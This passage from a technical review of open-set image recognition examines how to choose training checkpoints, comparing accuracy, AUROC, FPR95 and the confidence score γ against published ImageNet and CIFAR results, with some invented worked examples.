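The study is limited to one architecture, apart from a preliminary test on vision transformers that agreed with the main findings, but it casts doubt on the idea that any gain in accuracy brings a gain in rejection. Krumpl and colleagues report that Wang, Vaze and Han, two of whom were behind the original claim, found a negative correlation between known-class and open-set performance in large-scale tests in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*. According to Krumpl and colleagues, the three did not see the rise at lower accuracies because they examined a narrow group of highly optimised networks, in experiments on training with outlier images.

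### Between networks and within one run

All the correlations above compare separately trained networks. Choosing a checkpoint is a different problem, because the candidates come from one run and share an architecture and a training recipe. "Better networks reject better" can be true while "the most accurate checkpoint of a run rejects best" is false, as these invented figures for three runs show:

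| Run | Accuracy at epoch 60 | AUROC at epoch 60 | Accuracy at epoch 100 | AUROC at epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak recipe | 70% | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Medium recipe | 80% | 82% | 82% | 80% |
| Strong recipe | 90% | 89% | 92% | 87% |

Across all six checkpoints, accuracy and AUROC have a correlation of 0.96, slightly higher than the one Vaze and colleagues found, so accuracy is a good basis for choosing a recipe. But within every run, the more accurate checkpoint has the lower AUROC, so choosing a checkpoint by accuracy lowers AUROC by two points each time. The overall correlation is still high because the differences between recipes outweigh this opposite pattern within each run.

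The size of the differences matters even if no such reversal happens. Accuracies in the TinyImageNet table range from 64.3% to 85.3%, whereas late checkpoints of one run often differ by a fraction of a point. Over so small a range, ranking checkpoints by accuracy can easily give the wrong order, even if the overall trend is strong. In Vaze and colleagues' own ImageNet results, for example, a network fine-tuned with ARPL had lower accuracy than the ordinary classifier (78.2% against 78.8%) but higher AUROC on both the easy unknowns (79.3% against 78.7%) and the hard ones (74.0% against 72.8%).

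Their finding that longer training improves rejection doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from comparing the final models from separate runs, which also had different learning-rate schedules. They plotted AUROC over a single run, but only to compare ways of scoring the outputs.

### Rejection from epoch to epoch

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Unleashing Mask*, tracked how well a network rejected unknown inputs during training. They trained DenseNet-101, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and tested it on three datasets of unknown images. Their rejection score was the energy score, which is computed from the sum of the exponentials of all the logits and depends mostly on the largest logit. They measured FPR95, the FPR when 95% of known samples are accepted.

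FPR95 was best around epoch 60 and then got worse, even though accuracy on the known test images kept improving and the loss on them kept falling. So this was not overfitting in the usual sense, and neither known-class metric would have shown it. Zhu and colleagues also found that an intermediate stage of training was better than the final one when they used a second architecture, used CIFAR-100 as the known data, or tried four learning-rate schedules.

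Zhu and colleagues conclude that such a stage "always" exists, a stronger claim than these tests support. The best of 100 epochs will nearly always beat the last one, if only by chance. The steady decline after epoch 60, which appears in results from several runs, is better evidence than the peak alone. They show this decline as curves but don't give a number for its size between epoch 60 and epoch 100.

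The mechanism they propose is memorisation of atypical samples. Networks tend to learn typical images first. By epoch 60, most of the known images the network still mislabelled were unusual examples of their class, close to the boundary between classes. Later training fits these too, which improves labelling but makes the features of the known classes more varied and the network more confident about unknown images.

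To test this, they took the network from epoch 60 and selected two small groups of training images, one with a high loss (atypical) and one with a low loss (typical). The network labelled only 3.5% of the smallest atypical CIFAR-10 group (200 images) correctly. They then continued training on one group or the other. In all 12 comparisons (two architectures, two datasets and three group sizes), FPR95 was worse after training on the atypical images than on the typical ones, by 0.5 to 14.5 percentage points.

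This only partly supports the proposed mechanism. Training on a few hundred images is very different from the last 40 epochs of a normal run, and it seems to harm rejection by itself. For DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10, FPR95 was above 50% after training on either group, while the fully trained network had 42.7% in the main comparison.

The mechanism also seems to conflict with Vaze and colleagues' observation that feature vectors grow longer for known classes than for unknown ones throughout training. Both can be true, because the average gap may widen while the scores of the most confident unknown images rise into the range of the known ones. FPR95 depends on that overlap rather than on the averages.

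Zhu and colleagues built a method to undo the late training. They switch off a random part of a finished network's weights, which makes it mislabel atypical images first, and record the resulting loss. Then they train the complete network until its own loss returns to about that level. The next table compares the networks before and after this treatment on CIFAR-10, with the energy score:

| Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
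|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | 94.0% | 92.8% | 42.7% | 33.3% |
| WideResNet-40-4 | 93.9% | 92.7% | 58.5% | 40.4% |

Zhu and colleagues use these figures to reconcile their finding with the earlier correlation. DenseNet-101 is the more accurate network and rejects better, but each network rejects better after losing some accuracy. The comparison between networks is weak evidence, since their accuracies differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. The changes within each network are much larger than that variation, but the treated networks are not saved checkpoints, so the table gives at most a rough idea of how much keeping epoch 60 would help. The method doesn't need unknown images for training, but Zhu and colleagues used house numbers as validation outliers to decide how much of the network to switch off.

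A lower FPR95 also does not guarantee a better open-set classifier. On CIFAR-100, the treatment reduced FPR95 from 78.5% to 74.1%, but accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.6% and AUROC hardly changed. With accuracy ten percentage points lower, the classifier may well have a lower CCR at the thresholds that matter. FPR95 is also measured at a very permissive threshold, where these networks accept a third or more of the unknown images. The best epoch at an FPR of 0.01 could be earlier or later than epoch 60.

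A smaller comparison in the same study tests accuracy as a selection rule most directly. For both architectures, Zhu and colleagues compared the ordinary network with one trained using early stopping on accuracy. They used the energy score and ODIN, which divides the logits by a large constant and slightly alters the image before applying softmax. Each cell gives the value for the ordinary network, then the value with early stopping.

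| Network | Score | Accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-101 | ODIN | 93.67% → 93.69% | 40.7% → 38.9% | 91.7% → 92.1% |
| DenseNet-101 | Energy | 93.67% → 93.69% | 38.3% → 37.8% | 92.7% → 92.8% |
| WideResNet-40-4 | ODIN | 93.86% → 93.99% | 60.1% → 65.1% | 86.2% → 83.8% |
| WideResNet-40-4 | Energy | 93.86% → 93.99% | 58.5% → 67.6% | 87.7% → 88.1% |

For DenseNet-101, early stopping on accuracy helped slightly, but the gains could be chance. For WideResNet-40-4, early stopping raised FPR95 by five points with ODIN and nine with the energy score, though AUROC with the energy score improved a little. Accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

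## A confidence score that counts known and negative samples together

The early-stopping rule in that comparison used only known images. The confidence score γ of Palechor and colleagues combines an average over the known validation samples with an average over the negatives:

γ+ = average over known samples of (probability of the true class)

γ− = average over negatives of (1 − largest known-class probability + c)

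γ = (γ+ + γ−) / 2

The formula does not require a threshold. Its constant c is 1/K for a network with one output per known class, as in plain softmax and entropic training, and 0 for a network with a background class.

### The terms of the formula

A known sample adds the probability of its true class to γ+, whether or not the network labels it correctly. Unlike accuracy, γ+ therefore rises when the network becomes more confident about a correct label. It is also less sensitive than cross-entropy to a single bad sample. Lowering the true-class probability of checkpoint A's mislabelled sample from 0.10 to 0.01 would nearly double the cross-entropy but only reduce γ+ from 0.80 to 0.78.

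The score for a negative sample depends on the largest probability given to any known class, regardless of which class that is. The background output doesn't enter the formula directly. If a negative image gets a probability of 0.90 for background and its largest known-class probability is 0.06, it contributes 0.94 to the average.

The 1/K term corrects for the fact that the maximum softmax score over K classes cannot fall below 1/K. A two-class network that gives every negative sample probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has the lowest possible maximum score, but its γ− would be only 0.5 without the correction, instead of 1. A network with a background class needs no correction because it can give every known class a probability of 0.

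Because c is the same at every epoch of a run, it does not affect which checkpoint is selected. It only puts the scores of different training methods on a more similar scale. The adjustment is tiny when there are many classes (0.007 on γ− for P3's 151 classes).

A γ of 1 requires a probability of 1 for the true class of every known sample. Every negative must also get equal probabilities for all known classes or, with a background class, a probability of 0 for each of them. Entropic and background-class training both train the classifier to produce these outputs. Plain softmax training has no loss term for negatives, so it doesn't directly increase γ−.

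γ averages the known and negative samples separately, so doubling the number of negatives of the same kind would hardly change it. Doubling them would, however, give rejection more weight in the validation loss.

### The score for checkpoints A and B

For the two invented checkpoints with ten known classes, with the unknowns standing in for negatives, the formula gives these values:

| Quantity | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
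|---|---|---|
| γ+ | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Average largest probability on unknowns | 0.774 | 0.38 |
| γ− | 1 − 0.774 + 0.1 = 0.326 | 1 − 0.38 + 0.1 = 0.72 |
| γ | 0.563 | 0.675 |

So γ selects B, as AUROC does, while accuracy and cross-entropy select A.

Apart from a constant and the contribution of known samples that the classifier mislabels, γ is half the average gap between CCR and FPR as the threshold moves evenly from 0 to 1. An unknown sample whose largest probability is 0.60 passes at 60% of the thresholds, so the average FPR equals the average largest probability on the unknowns. Similarly, the average CCR equals γ+ without the contribution of the mislabelled samples. The average CCR and FPR are 0.78 and 0.774 for A, and 0.51 and 0.38 for B.

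This average weights every threshold equally, which can be a serious weakness. In a very confident network, most of the useful thresholds may lie between 0.95 and 1, a twentieth of the range. Suppose A's two highest-scoring unknowns, at 0.995 and 0.975, both dropped to 0.955. A threshold just above 0.955 would then reject every unknown and accept all four correctly labelled samples, so the CCR at an FPR of zero would rise from zero to 80%. A would now have a higher CCR than B at every FPR, but its γ would rise only from 0.563 to 0.569, still far below B's. Its AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores, would rise from 0.64 to 0.88, also still below B's.

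### A network that has learned nothing

A network that gives every class the same probability for every image, as an untrained network nearly does, has a γ+ of 1/K and a γ− of 1. Its γ is therefore (1 + 1/K)/2, which is just above 0.5 when K is large. With a background class, γ is exactly 0.5.

Palechor and colleagues' published test results for epoch 120 show how little a fully trained network may gain over it. For these results, they calculated γ− on unknowns rather than on the negatives that a selection step would use. The last two columns are calculated from their figures and the definition.

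| Protocol and training | γ+ | γ− on unknowns | γ | γ with equal outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, plain softmax | 0.665 | 0.470 | 0.568 | 0.504 |
| P1, background class | 0.650 | 0.520 | 0.585 | 0.500 |
| P1, entropic | 0.663 | 0.846 | 0.755 | 0.504 |
| P2, plain softmax | 0.665 | 0.341 | 0.503 | 0.517 |
| P2, background class | 0.598 | 0.480 | 0.539 | 0.500 |
| P2, entropic | 0.592 | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.517 |
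| P3, plain softmax | 0.767 | 0.240 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| P3, background class | 0.753 | 0.344 | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| P3, entropic | 0.684 | 0.687 | 0.686 | 0.503 |

On P2, the plain softmax network scores 0.503, below the 0.517 of a network that has learned nothing and gives all 30 classes equal outputs. On P3, the two networks score the same. But the trained P2 network labels 68.3% of the known test images correctly, and at an FPR of 0.1 it still correctly labels and accepts 44.3%. The network with equal outputs would be right about 3% of the time, and no threshold could separate any known image from an unknown one.

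The low score comes from comparing averages of two different quantities. A γ− of 0.341 means that the largest probability on P2's unknowns averages 0.692, which is above the 0.665 that the true class averages on known images. But the network mislabels nearly a third of the known images, which lowers γ+ because their true class gets at most half of the probability. For γ+ to reach 0.665, the correctly labelled images must average at least 0.74. These images are therefore more confidently classified on average than the unknowns, so a threshold is of some use.

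The plain softmax network would probably score even lower on validation negatives. P2's negatives are other hunting dogs, and Bisgin and colleagues found that networks trained this way had more trouble rejecting them than the unknowns, with an AUROC of 0.70 against 0.77. So the highest γ for plain softmax may come from a network that has barely begun to learn. Palechor and colleagues recommend the score for networks trained with negatives but not for plain softmax.

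### Changing the scale of the logits

The score also depends on the scale of the logits, even though that scale may have no effect on rejection. Engineers often adjust a trained network's confidence by dividing its logits by a number T, the temperature, before softmax. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together, and lowering it pushes the largest towards 1.

With two classes, the largest probability is 1/(1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the difference between the higher and lower logits and T is the temperature. A sample with a larger d has a higher score at every temperature, so changing T doesn't change the order of the samples or their predicted labels. For any threshold at one temperature, there is a threshold at any other temperature that accepts the same samples, so the OSCR curve stays the same.

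Take two correctly labelled known samples with logit differences of 4 and 2, and two negatives with differences of 1 and 0.5:

| Temperature | γ+ | γ− | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.000 | 0.569 | 0.784 |
| 1 | 0.931 | 0.823 | 0.877 |
| 4 | 0.677 | 0.953 | 0.815 |

At all three temperatures, some threshold accepts both known samples and rejects both negatives, but γ varies by more than 0.09. Something similar can happen between epochs. If training scales up all the logits by the same factor, it has the same effect as lowering the temperature. One checkpoint can then have a higher γ than another even though both have the same OSCR curve.

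With three or more classes, changing the temperature may change the curve itself, because it can change which inputs score higher. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), which studies classifiers that can decline to answer, gives a three-class example in which one input has logits of −2, −3 and −3 and another has logits of 0, −0.1 and −3. At a temperature of 1, the first input has the higher score (0.576 against 0.512), but at a temperature of 3, the second does (0.428 against 0.411). The higher temperature lowers the first input's score more because both of its other logits are moderately below the highest, while the second input has one just below and one far below.

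The same work argues that such reversals are rare because they need finely tuned logits. They are easy to construct, however. In a four-class example from *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025), three images rank in a different order at each of the temperatures 0.3, 1 and 3. One would have to measure how often this happens in a real validation set.

If a system uses the largest logit as its rejection score, changing the temperature never changes the order of the scores, however many classes there are. However, γ does not measure this score. Adding the same number to all of an image's logits changes the largest logit but not the softmax probabilities, so a checkpoint could become better or worse at rejecting unknowns by their largest logit without any change in γ.

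### The equal weights

Averaging γ+ and γ− weights them equally, so a drop of 0.1 in the average true-class probability on known samples lowers the score as much as a rise of 0.1 in the average largest probability on negatives. The derivation does not require equal weights, so using them amounts to judging that the two changes are equally harmful.

A more general version of the score would be wγ+ + (1 − w)γ−, where w is the weight on known samples and is chosen for the application. Checkpoint A leads by 0.17 on γ+ and B leads by 0.394 on γ−, so the choice changes from B to A once w exceeds about 0.70.

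Palechor and colleagues object that macro-F1 treats errors with different consequences equally. The same objection applies to γ, although its separate terms, γ+ and γ−, make the weighting easy to see and change. When a person must check every accepted case, γ− deserves more weight. For low-security automated uses, Palechor and colleagues prioritize a high CCR, so γ+ should get more weight. But changing the weight w would not make γ sensitive to the narrow range of high thresholds that often determines the CCR at low FPR.

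### Reading the two halves during training

Plotting γ+ and γ− separately over the epochs can show what a network is learning, even if their average is a doubtful basis for choosing a checkpoint. Palechor and colleagues use the curves this way for all three protocols. In the first epochs, γ+ is low and γ− is close to 1 because every known class still has a low probability, so a high γ− this early is not evidence that the network has learned to reject unknown samples. As the network learns to label known samples, γ+ rises, and it is then useful to check how far γ− falls.

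With entropic training, γ− stays high. On P1 it remains close to 1 throughout, so the network becomes confident about dogs but not about the other animals that serve as negatives. γ− is lower with a background class, and Palechor and colleagues suggest that a higher weight for negatives might improve this method.

The size of the weights makes this plausible. All classes have the same total weight, so the background class on P2 has 1/31 of the total (about 3%). Entropic training gives every image the same weight, and negatives make up 52% of P2's training images. On P1 and P3, the background class has less than 1% of the total weight, while negatives make up 37% and 39% of the images. But the two methods also differ in their targets and outputs, so only training with other weights could show how much the weights contribute.

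For entropic training they suggest the opposite change, a lower weight for negatives, which might raise γ+ at some cost to γ−. In the epoch-120 results on P3, γ+ is 0.684 for the entropic network and 0.767 for plain softmax, but the two networks' accuracies are much closer, at 76.3% and 77.7%. Most of the difference in γ+ therefore seems to come from lower confidence rather than more labelling errors, and raising that confidence would not necessarily improve the OSCR curve. Plotting accuracy next to γ+ helps to tell the two causes apart.

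Neither curve shows changes in individual classes. If the true-class probability for one of P1's 116 dog breeds fell from 0.66 to zero, γ+ would drop by only about 0.006, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between epochs. Averaging over classes could therefore hide the damage that van den Bergh and colleagues found in known classes resembling the negatives, unless engineers also computed γ+ for each class.

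Their results are also a reason not to judge background-class training by a low γ− alone. They found that, on the same three protocols, a network with an extra class performed better than Objectosphere and Outlier Exposure, two methods that, like entropic training, flatten the known-class probabilities on negatives. They used a different optimiser and learning-rate schedule from Palechor and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The extra-class network did best with rejection scores that use the length of the feature vector. γ uses only softmax probabilities, so it cannot measure how well such scores work.

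## How the confidence score changed the chosen checkpoint

In the supplement to their ImageNet protocols, Palechor and colleagues compare two checkpoints from each of nine training runs, one for each combination of training method and protocol. One checkpoint is from the last epoch, the 120th, and the other is the one with the highest γ, a score that averages confidence in the right label on known validation images and lack of confidence on negative ones. All nine networks are ResNet-50s trained with a learning rate of 0.001.

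The next table gives their results on the known and unknown test images. Each cell shows the value at epoch 120, then the value at the epoch with the highest γ. "None" means no threshold gives an FPR that low.

| Protocol and training | Epoch chosen by γ | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Known-class accuracy (FPR 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1, plain softmax | 20 | 32.6% → 54.3% | 54.9% → 66.4% | 67.8% → 66.7% |
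| P1, background class | 99 | 34.2% → 42.0% | 51.9% → 57.2% | 66.3% → 67.3% |
| P1, entropic | 105 | 40.9% → 53.5% | 66.7% → 68.3% | 68.4% → 69.4% |
| P2, plain softmax | 39 | 18.9% → 13.4% | 44.3% → 38.4% | 68.3% → 65.9% |
| P2, background class | 113 | 11.1% → 15.6% | 33.9% → 36.8% | 61.6% → 65.8% |
| P2, entropic | 101 | 23.3% → 22.3% | 47.6% → 47.3% | 66.4% → 66.6% |
| P3, plain softmax | 15 | none → 23.9% | 54.0% → 50.9% | 77.7% → 74.5% |
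| P3, background class | 115 | 24.1% → 24.3% | 54.3% → 53.9% | 76.4% → 76.1% |
| P3, entropic | 114 | 29.8% → 26.6% | 56.8% → 58.5% | 76.3% → 77.2% |

For the six networks trained with negatives, γ peaked between epochs 99 and 115, close to the end of the run, but for plain softmax it peaked at epochs 15, 20 and 39. The three softmax networks already labelled between 65.9% and 74.5% of the known test images correctly at those epochs, although the formula could in principle give its highest score to a network that has barely begun to learn.

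### Plain softmax on the three protocols

On P1, the early checkpoint is much better at rejecting unknown images. At an FPR of 0.01, the network from epoch 20 correctly labels and accepts about 1,260 more of the 5,800 known test images than the network from epoch 120. If the system rejects nothing, the early network labels only about 64 fewer images correctly. At an FPR of 0.001, the early network's CCR is 27.0% and the later network's is 7.7%, although the threshold there depends on only about eight accepted unknown images.

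The two halves of γ, calculated on the test images, show what changed between these epochs. From epoch 20 to epoch 120, the average probability of the true class on known images rose from 0.58 to 0.67, while the average largest probability on unknown images rose from 0.10 to 0.54. The extra hundred epochs therefore raised the network's confidence much more on unknown images, such as bagels and fire engines, than on known images of dogs. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where rejection got worse in the later epochs while accuracy was still improving.

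On P2, the same rule chose a worse network. At epoch 39, which the rule chose, the CCR is 5.5 percentage points lower than at epoch 120 at an FPR of 0.01 and 5.9 points lower at an FPR of 0.1, and accuracy is 2.4 points lower. Chance may explain part of the difference at an FPR of 0.01, because only about 27 accepted unknown images determine the threshold, and five more or fewer would change the CCR by roughly two points. Chance is a much weaker explanation at an FPR of 0.1, where about 275 images determine the threshold. Unlike the network from epoch 120, the one from epoch 39 has a usable threshold at an FPR of 0.001, but its CCR there is only 3.1%.

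With the unknown test images in place of the validation negatives, γ calculated from the published halves is still higher at epoch 39 (0.566) than at epoch 120 (0.503). So better validation data would not have corrected the order of these two networks, even though the negatives are hunting dogs and most of the unknowns are other kinds of animal. The average largest probability on unknown images is 0.51 at epoch 39 and 0.69 at epoch 120, and this difference outweighs the lower confidence on known images at epoch 39. The average doesn't show that the scores of known and unknown images overlap more at epoch 39 at the thresholds that matter.

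On P3, the better checkpoint depends on what share of unknown inputs the application can accept. If the limit is 1%, only the network from epoch 15 is usable, while the network from epoch 120 is better if the limit is 10%. At epoch 120, no threshold gives an FPR of 0.01, because more than 82 of the 8,200 unknown images have a score that the computer stores as exactly 1. The network from epoch 15 has fewer such scores, and its curve extends down to an FPR of 0.001, where the CCR is 8.3%. However, it labels about 240 fewer of the 7,550 known images correctly (3.2 percentage points) when the system rejects nothing, and its CCR is 3.1 points lower at an FPR of 0.1.

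### Changing the rejection score instead of the epoch

That conclusion about P3 holds only if the system uses the maximum softmax score. The largest logit is not limited to 1, so a network whose softmax scores have reached that limit may still separate known from unknown images by their logits. Bisgin and colleagues evaluated plain softmax networks after epoch 120 with both scores. Their softmax results are within one percentage point of Palechor and colleagues' results at the FPRs in the next table, so the networks are probably the same or very similar.

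| Protocol | FPR | Epoch 120, softmax score | Epoch chosen by γ, softmax score | Epoch 120, largest logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.01 | 32.6% | 54.3% | 50.3% |
| P1 | 0.1 | 54.9% | 66.4% | 65.6% |
| P2 | 0.01 | 18.9% | 13.4% | 28.0% |
| P2 | 0.1 | 44.3% | 38.4% | 50.1% |
| P3 | 0.01 | none | 23.9% | 21.1% |
| P3 | 0.1 | 54.0% | 50.9% | 51.9% |

On P2, the largest logit at epoch 120 is better than the softmax score at either epoch. On P3, the largest logit comes within three points of the early network at an FPR of 0.01 and matches it at 0.001 (8.4% against 8.3%), without the early network's loss of accuracy. On P1, the largest logit provides most of the gain at an FPR of 0.01 but only about a third of it at 0.001, where its CCR is 14.2%.

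For plain softmax, using a different rejection score at the last epoch achieved much of the gain in γ from going back to an early epoch. Neither study reports results for the largest logit at the early epochs, so it is unknown whether combining the two changes would give a larger gain than either alone.

### The recommendation against γ for plain softmax

Palechor and colleagues recommend γ only for training with negatives, because with plain softmax the rule picks a network from early in training, whose accuracy on known classes is not good.

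This reason fits P3 and, to a lesser extent, P2. It fits P1 badly, because accuracy there falls by 1.1 points while the gain at an FPR of 0.01 is 21.7 points, the largest in the comparison. The main paper also concentrates on low FPRs. At an FPR of 0.01, the plain softmax network from epoch 20 has the highest CCR of all the P1 networks, although it was trained without negative images. Its CCR is 54.3%, slightly higher than the 53.5% of the entropic network at its own selected epoch.

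A better argument for the recommendation is that the result is hard to predict. The rule helped on P1, where the unknowns look nothing like dogs, and hurt on P2, where they are mostly other four-legged animals. An engineer with only known and negative validation images does not know which kind of unknowns the network will receive. Three runs are also too few to show that the distance between known and unknown classes caused the difference.

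In P1, the choice of checkpoint also affects the comparison between training methods. At an FPR of 0.01, entropic training is 8.3 points ahead of plain softmax at epoch 120, but plain softmax is 0.8 points ahead at the selected epochs, which is too little to call a real lead. Comparing the methods only at epoch 120 would therefore suggest that training with negatives has a large benefit at this FPR, which is absent at the selected epochs. At an FPR of 0.1, entropic training is ahead in both comparisons, but its lead shrinks from 11.8 points at epoch 120 to 1.9 points at the selected epochs.

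### Networks trained with negatives

The recommendation to use γ relies on the other six networks. With entropic training on P1, the selected epoch is better throughout. The CCR rises by 12.6 points at an FPR of 0.01 and from 19.5% to 28.3% at an FPR of 0.001, and accuracy rises by one point. But γ on the same test images differs by only 0.02 between the two epochs (0.775 against 0.755). Such a large improvement with such a small difference in γ suggests some luck, since other epochs with nearly the same γ may have had quite different CCRs.

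With entropic training, the results on the other two protocols are mixed. On P2, the changes are one point or less. On P3, the selected epoch is 1.7 points better at an FPR of 0.1 and 0.9 points better in accuracy, but 3.2 points worse at an FPR of 0.01, a difference of about 240 known images. Palechor and colleagues describe the entropic results as better or comparable on all protocols. "Comparable" is a generous description of the 3.2-point drop, although about a point of it could be due to chance in which unknown images score highest.

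The background-class networks improve on P1 and P2 and hardly change on P3. On P1, the CCR at an FPR of 0.001 also rises, from 14.6% to 16.7%. On P2, accuracy rises by 4.2 points and the CCR rises at both lower FPRs, probably because epoch 120 was a bad epoch in this run rather than because γ avoided overfitting. The two checkpoints are only seven epochs apart, and overfitting rarely lowers accuracy that much so quickly. Palechor and colleagues mention no schedule for lowering the learning rate, and with a constant rate the weights can still change considerably from one epoch to the next at the end of training.

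The later figures of Bisgin and colleagues support this reading. They also report on a background-class network trained on P2 for 120 epochs with the same optimiser and learning rate, and its results differ from the earlier ones:

| P2, background class | CCR at FPR 0.01 | CCR at FPR 0.1 | Known-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 120, first study | 11.1% | 33.9% | 61.6% |
| Epoch 113, chosen by γ, first study | 15.6% | 36.8% | 65.8% |
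| Epoch 120, second study | 14.7% | 39.7% | 65.6% |

Without any selection, the second network does about as well as the one selected using γ. Its difference from the earlier network is unexplained and could be due to chance or a change in the program. The apparent benefit of selection on P2 (2.9 to 4.5 points) is similar in size to the difference between two reported results for the same recipe at the same epoch (3.6 to 5.8 points). On P1, at an FPR of 0.01, the second background-class network reaches 36.5%, while the first reaches 34.2%, or 42.0% at its selected epoch. Most of the gain from selection therefore remains even when the second network is the baseline.

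### What the comparison with epoch 120 leaves open

Palechor and colleagues compare choosing a checkpoint by γ with using the last epoch. They do not compare it with the usual practice of choosing the checkpoint that is most accurate on validation images, so their results cannot establish that γ is the better rule.

The omission matters most for the networks trained with negatives. In five of those six runs, the checkpoint with the highest γ is also more accurate on the test images than the last one. Selecting by accuracy might therefore also have avoided epoch 120, and might even have picked the same epochs as γ. Some of the improvement credited to γ may be available from any sensible selection method.

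With plain softmax, the two rules clearly differ because the epochs with the highest γ are less accurate than epoch 120 on all three protocols. These runs best show what γ adds beyond accuracy, and the results are one large gain, one loss and one trade-off.

Each row of the comparison also comes from a single run, so the comparison doesn't measure how much results vary between runs. Repeating the training from different random starting weights would show whether γ still selects similar epochs and whether the gains on P1 persist. The larger gains on P1 are well beyond what the choice of test images could explain, but this doesn't rule out variation between runs as a cause. The two background-class results for P2 suggest that this variation may be several points.

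### The fixed-epoch rule of 2024

In a 2024 comparison of 15 combinations of training method and rejection score, Bisgin and colleagues, including Palechor and Günther, stopped selecting checkpoints by a validation metric and used epoch 120 for every network to keep the methods comparable. They cite the plain softmax results as evidence that γ does not work for every training method. With plain softmax, γ reaches its best value after a few epochs, which they believe does not correspond to the best network obtainable. They still considered γ well suited to training with real negatives.

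They automated only the choice of epoch and still used known and negative validation images to tune OpenMax and two other methods that process the outputs of a trained network.

Their observation that no validation metric showed much overfitting offers limited reassurance, because the validation set contains no unknown classes. A network can get worse at rejecting unknowns without any change in those metrics. On P1, the earlier study's networks lost between 7.8 and 21.7 points of CCR at an FPR of 0.01 when the study used epoch 120 instead of the epoch with the highest γ. Using epoch 120 did almost no harm to the background-class network on P3, and it worked better for plain softmax on P2.

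The methods also receive different amounts of training over the same number of epochs, because plain softmax leaves out the negatives. *Redesign and Extension of Source Code Package for Open-Set Classification on ImageNet* (Heizmann, Kohler and Lebrec, 2024) describes a revised version of the group's program that removes every negative from the training data for this method. On P2, 120 epochs amount to about 3.5 million image presentations for plain softmax and 7.3 million for the two methods that use negatives. On P1 and P3, those two methods process about 60% more images than plain softmax. Each known image appears equally often in all three methods, which is a reasonable definition of equal treatment, but the networks may still be at different stages of learning after epoch 120.

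Using a fixed epoch has advantages for research. It requires no negatives, it cannot favour a network that suits a particular set of them, and it prevents researchers from giving their preferred method a more favourable selection rule. But an engineer who has already chosen a training method and needs one good network gains little from being able to compare methods fairly. The engineer must still choose how long to train instead of which checkpoint to keep, and Bisgin and colleagues test only 120 epochs.

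### The partial return in 2026

Van den Bergh and colleagues, again including Bisgin, Palechor and Günther, went back to early stopping on validation confidence. They included negatives in the confidence calculation for the methods that train with negatives. For plain softmax (which they call cross-entropy training) and ARPL, which train only on known samples, they used only known validation samples because including negatives had "yielded unreliable results".

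They do not describe those results, but the first study suggests a likely cause. Plain softmax training does nothing to keep γ− high, so the epoch at which γ peaks depends on how fast γ+ rises compared with how fast γ− falls. The peak can therefore come at epoch 15 on one dataset and at epoch 39 on another.

Without the negatives, only γ+ remains. Selection then takes account of labels and confidence but not of rejection, as it does with cross-entropy.

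The first study's results show what such a choice could mean in practice. On the test images, γ+ for plain softmax is higher at epoch 120 than at the early epoch in every protocol:

| Protocol | γ+ at the early epoch | γ+ at epoch 120 | Effect of preferring epoch 120 on CCR at FPR 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 0.584 | 0.665 | −11.5 points |
| P2 | 0.603 | 0.665 | +5.9 points |
| P3 | 0.677 | 0.767 | +3.1 points |

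If these were the only two candidates, selecting by γ+ would avoid the loss on P2 and keep the higher accuracy on P3. But it would give up the much better rejection on P1, and the known validation images would not show this. In a full run, γ+ might select neither epoch, so the table only indicates the direction in which it would shift the choice.

Because γ+ increases with confidence, selecting by it can also make low FPRs unreachable if the scores of some unknown images reach 1. On P3, the cross-entropy network of van den Bergh and colleagues again has no usable softmax threshold at an FPR of 0.001. But their Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere networks, which they selected with negatives included, have none either, so restricting selection to known samples cannot be the only cause.

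The restriction makes the comparison fairer in one respect. A network that needs no negatives for training or checkpoint selection shows what is possible for someone who has none. If the researchers had used negatives to choose its checkpoint, the method would have lost that advantage.

However, the methods under comparison now use different selection rules, a difference that the fixed epoch had avoided. On P1, with the softmax score and an FPR of 0.01, the CCR is 62.2% for the network with an extra class for negatives and 53.4% for cross-entropy. In the first study, using a different epoch changed the result for plain softmax on P1 by more than twice this 8.8-point gap. Some of the gap could come from the selection rule instead of the training method, but there is no way to tell how much because the results tables do not list the selected epochs.

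The newer training recipe may reduce this problem because it lowers the learning rate smoothly over the run. Its last checkpoints probably differ less from one another than they did with the constant rate that the first study appears to have used. Choosing epoch 113 over epoch 120 would then matter little, though choosing epoch 20 over epoch 120 could still matter a great deal. Selecting with negatives did not prevent magnitude collapse, the shrinking of features in known classes that resemble the negatives, in the Outlier Exposure and Objectosphere networks. A selection rule can only choose among the checkpoints that training produces, and all of them may have this fault.

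## Scores taken from the trade-off curve or at a fixed threshold

The confidence score γ weights every threshold equally, so it can miss changes in the narrow range of high thresholds that often decides the CCR at low FPR. Several other scores start from CCR and FPR themselves and differ in which part of the trade-off they count. For the invented checkpoints A and B, with five known and five unknown samples each, they give these values:

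| Score | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the OSCR curve | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| CCR summed over four FPRs (maximum 4) | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Mean of CCR and rejection rate, best threshold | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Harmonic mean of the same two rates, best threshold | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| F1 pooled over the known classes, best threshold | 0.73 | 0.75 |

B is ahead on all five scores, by margins ranging from a difference of 0.02 to a factor of three. Some of these comparisons reverse when unknown samples are rarer.

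### The area under the OSCR curve

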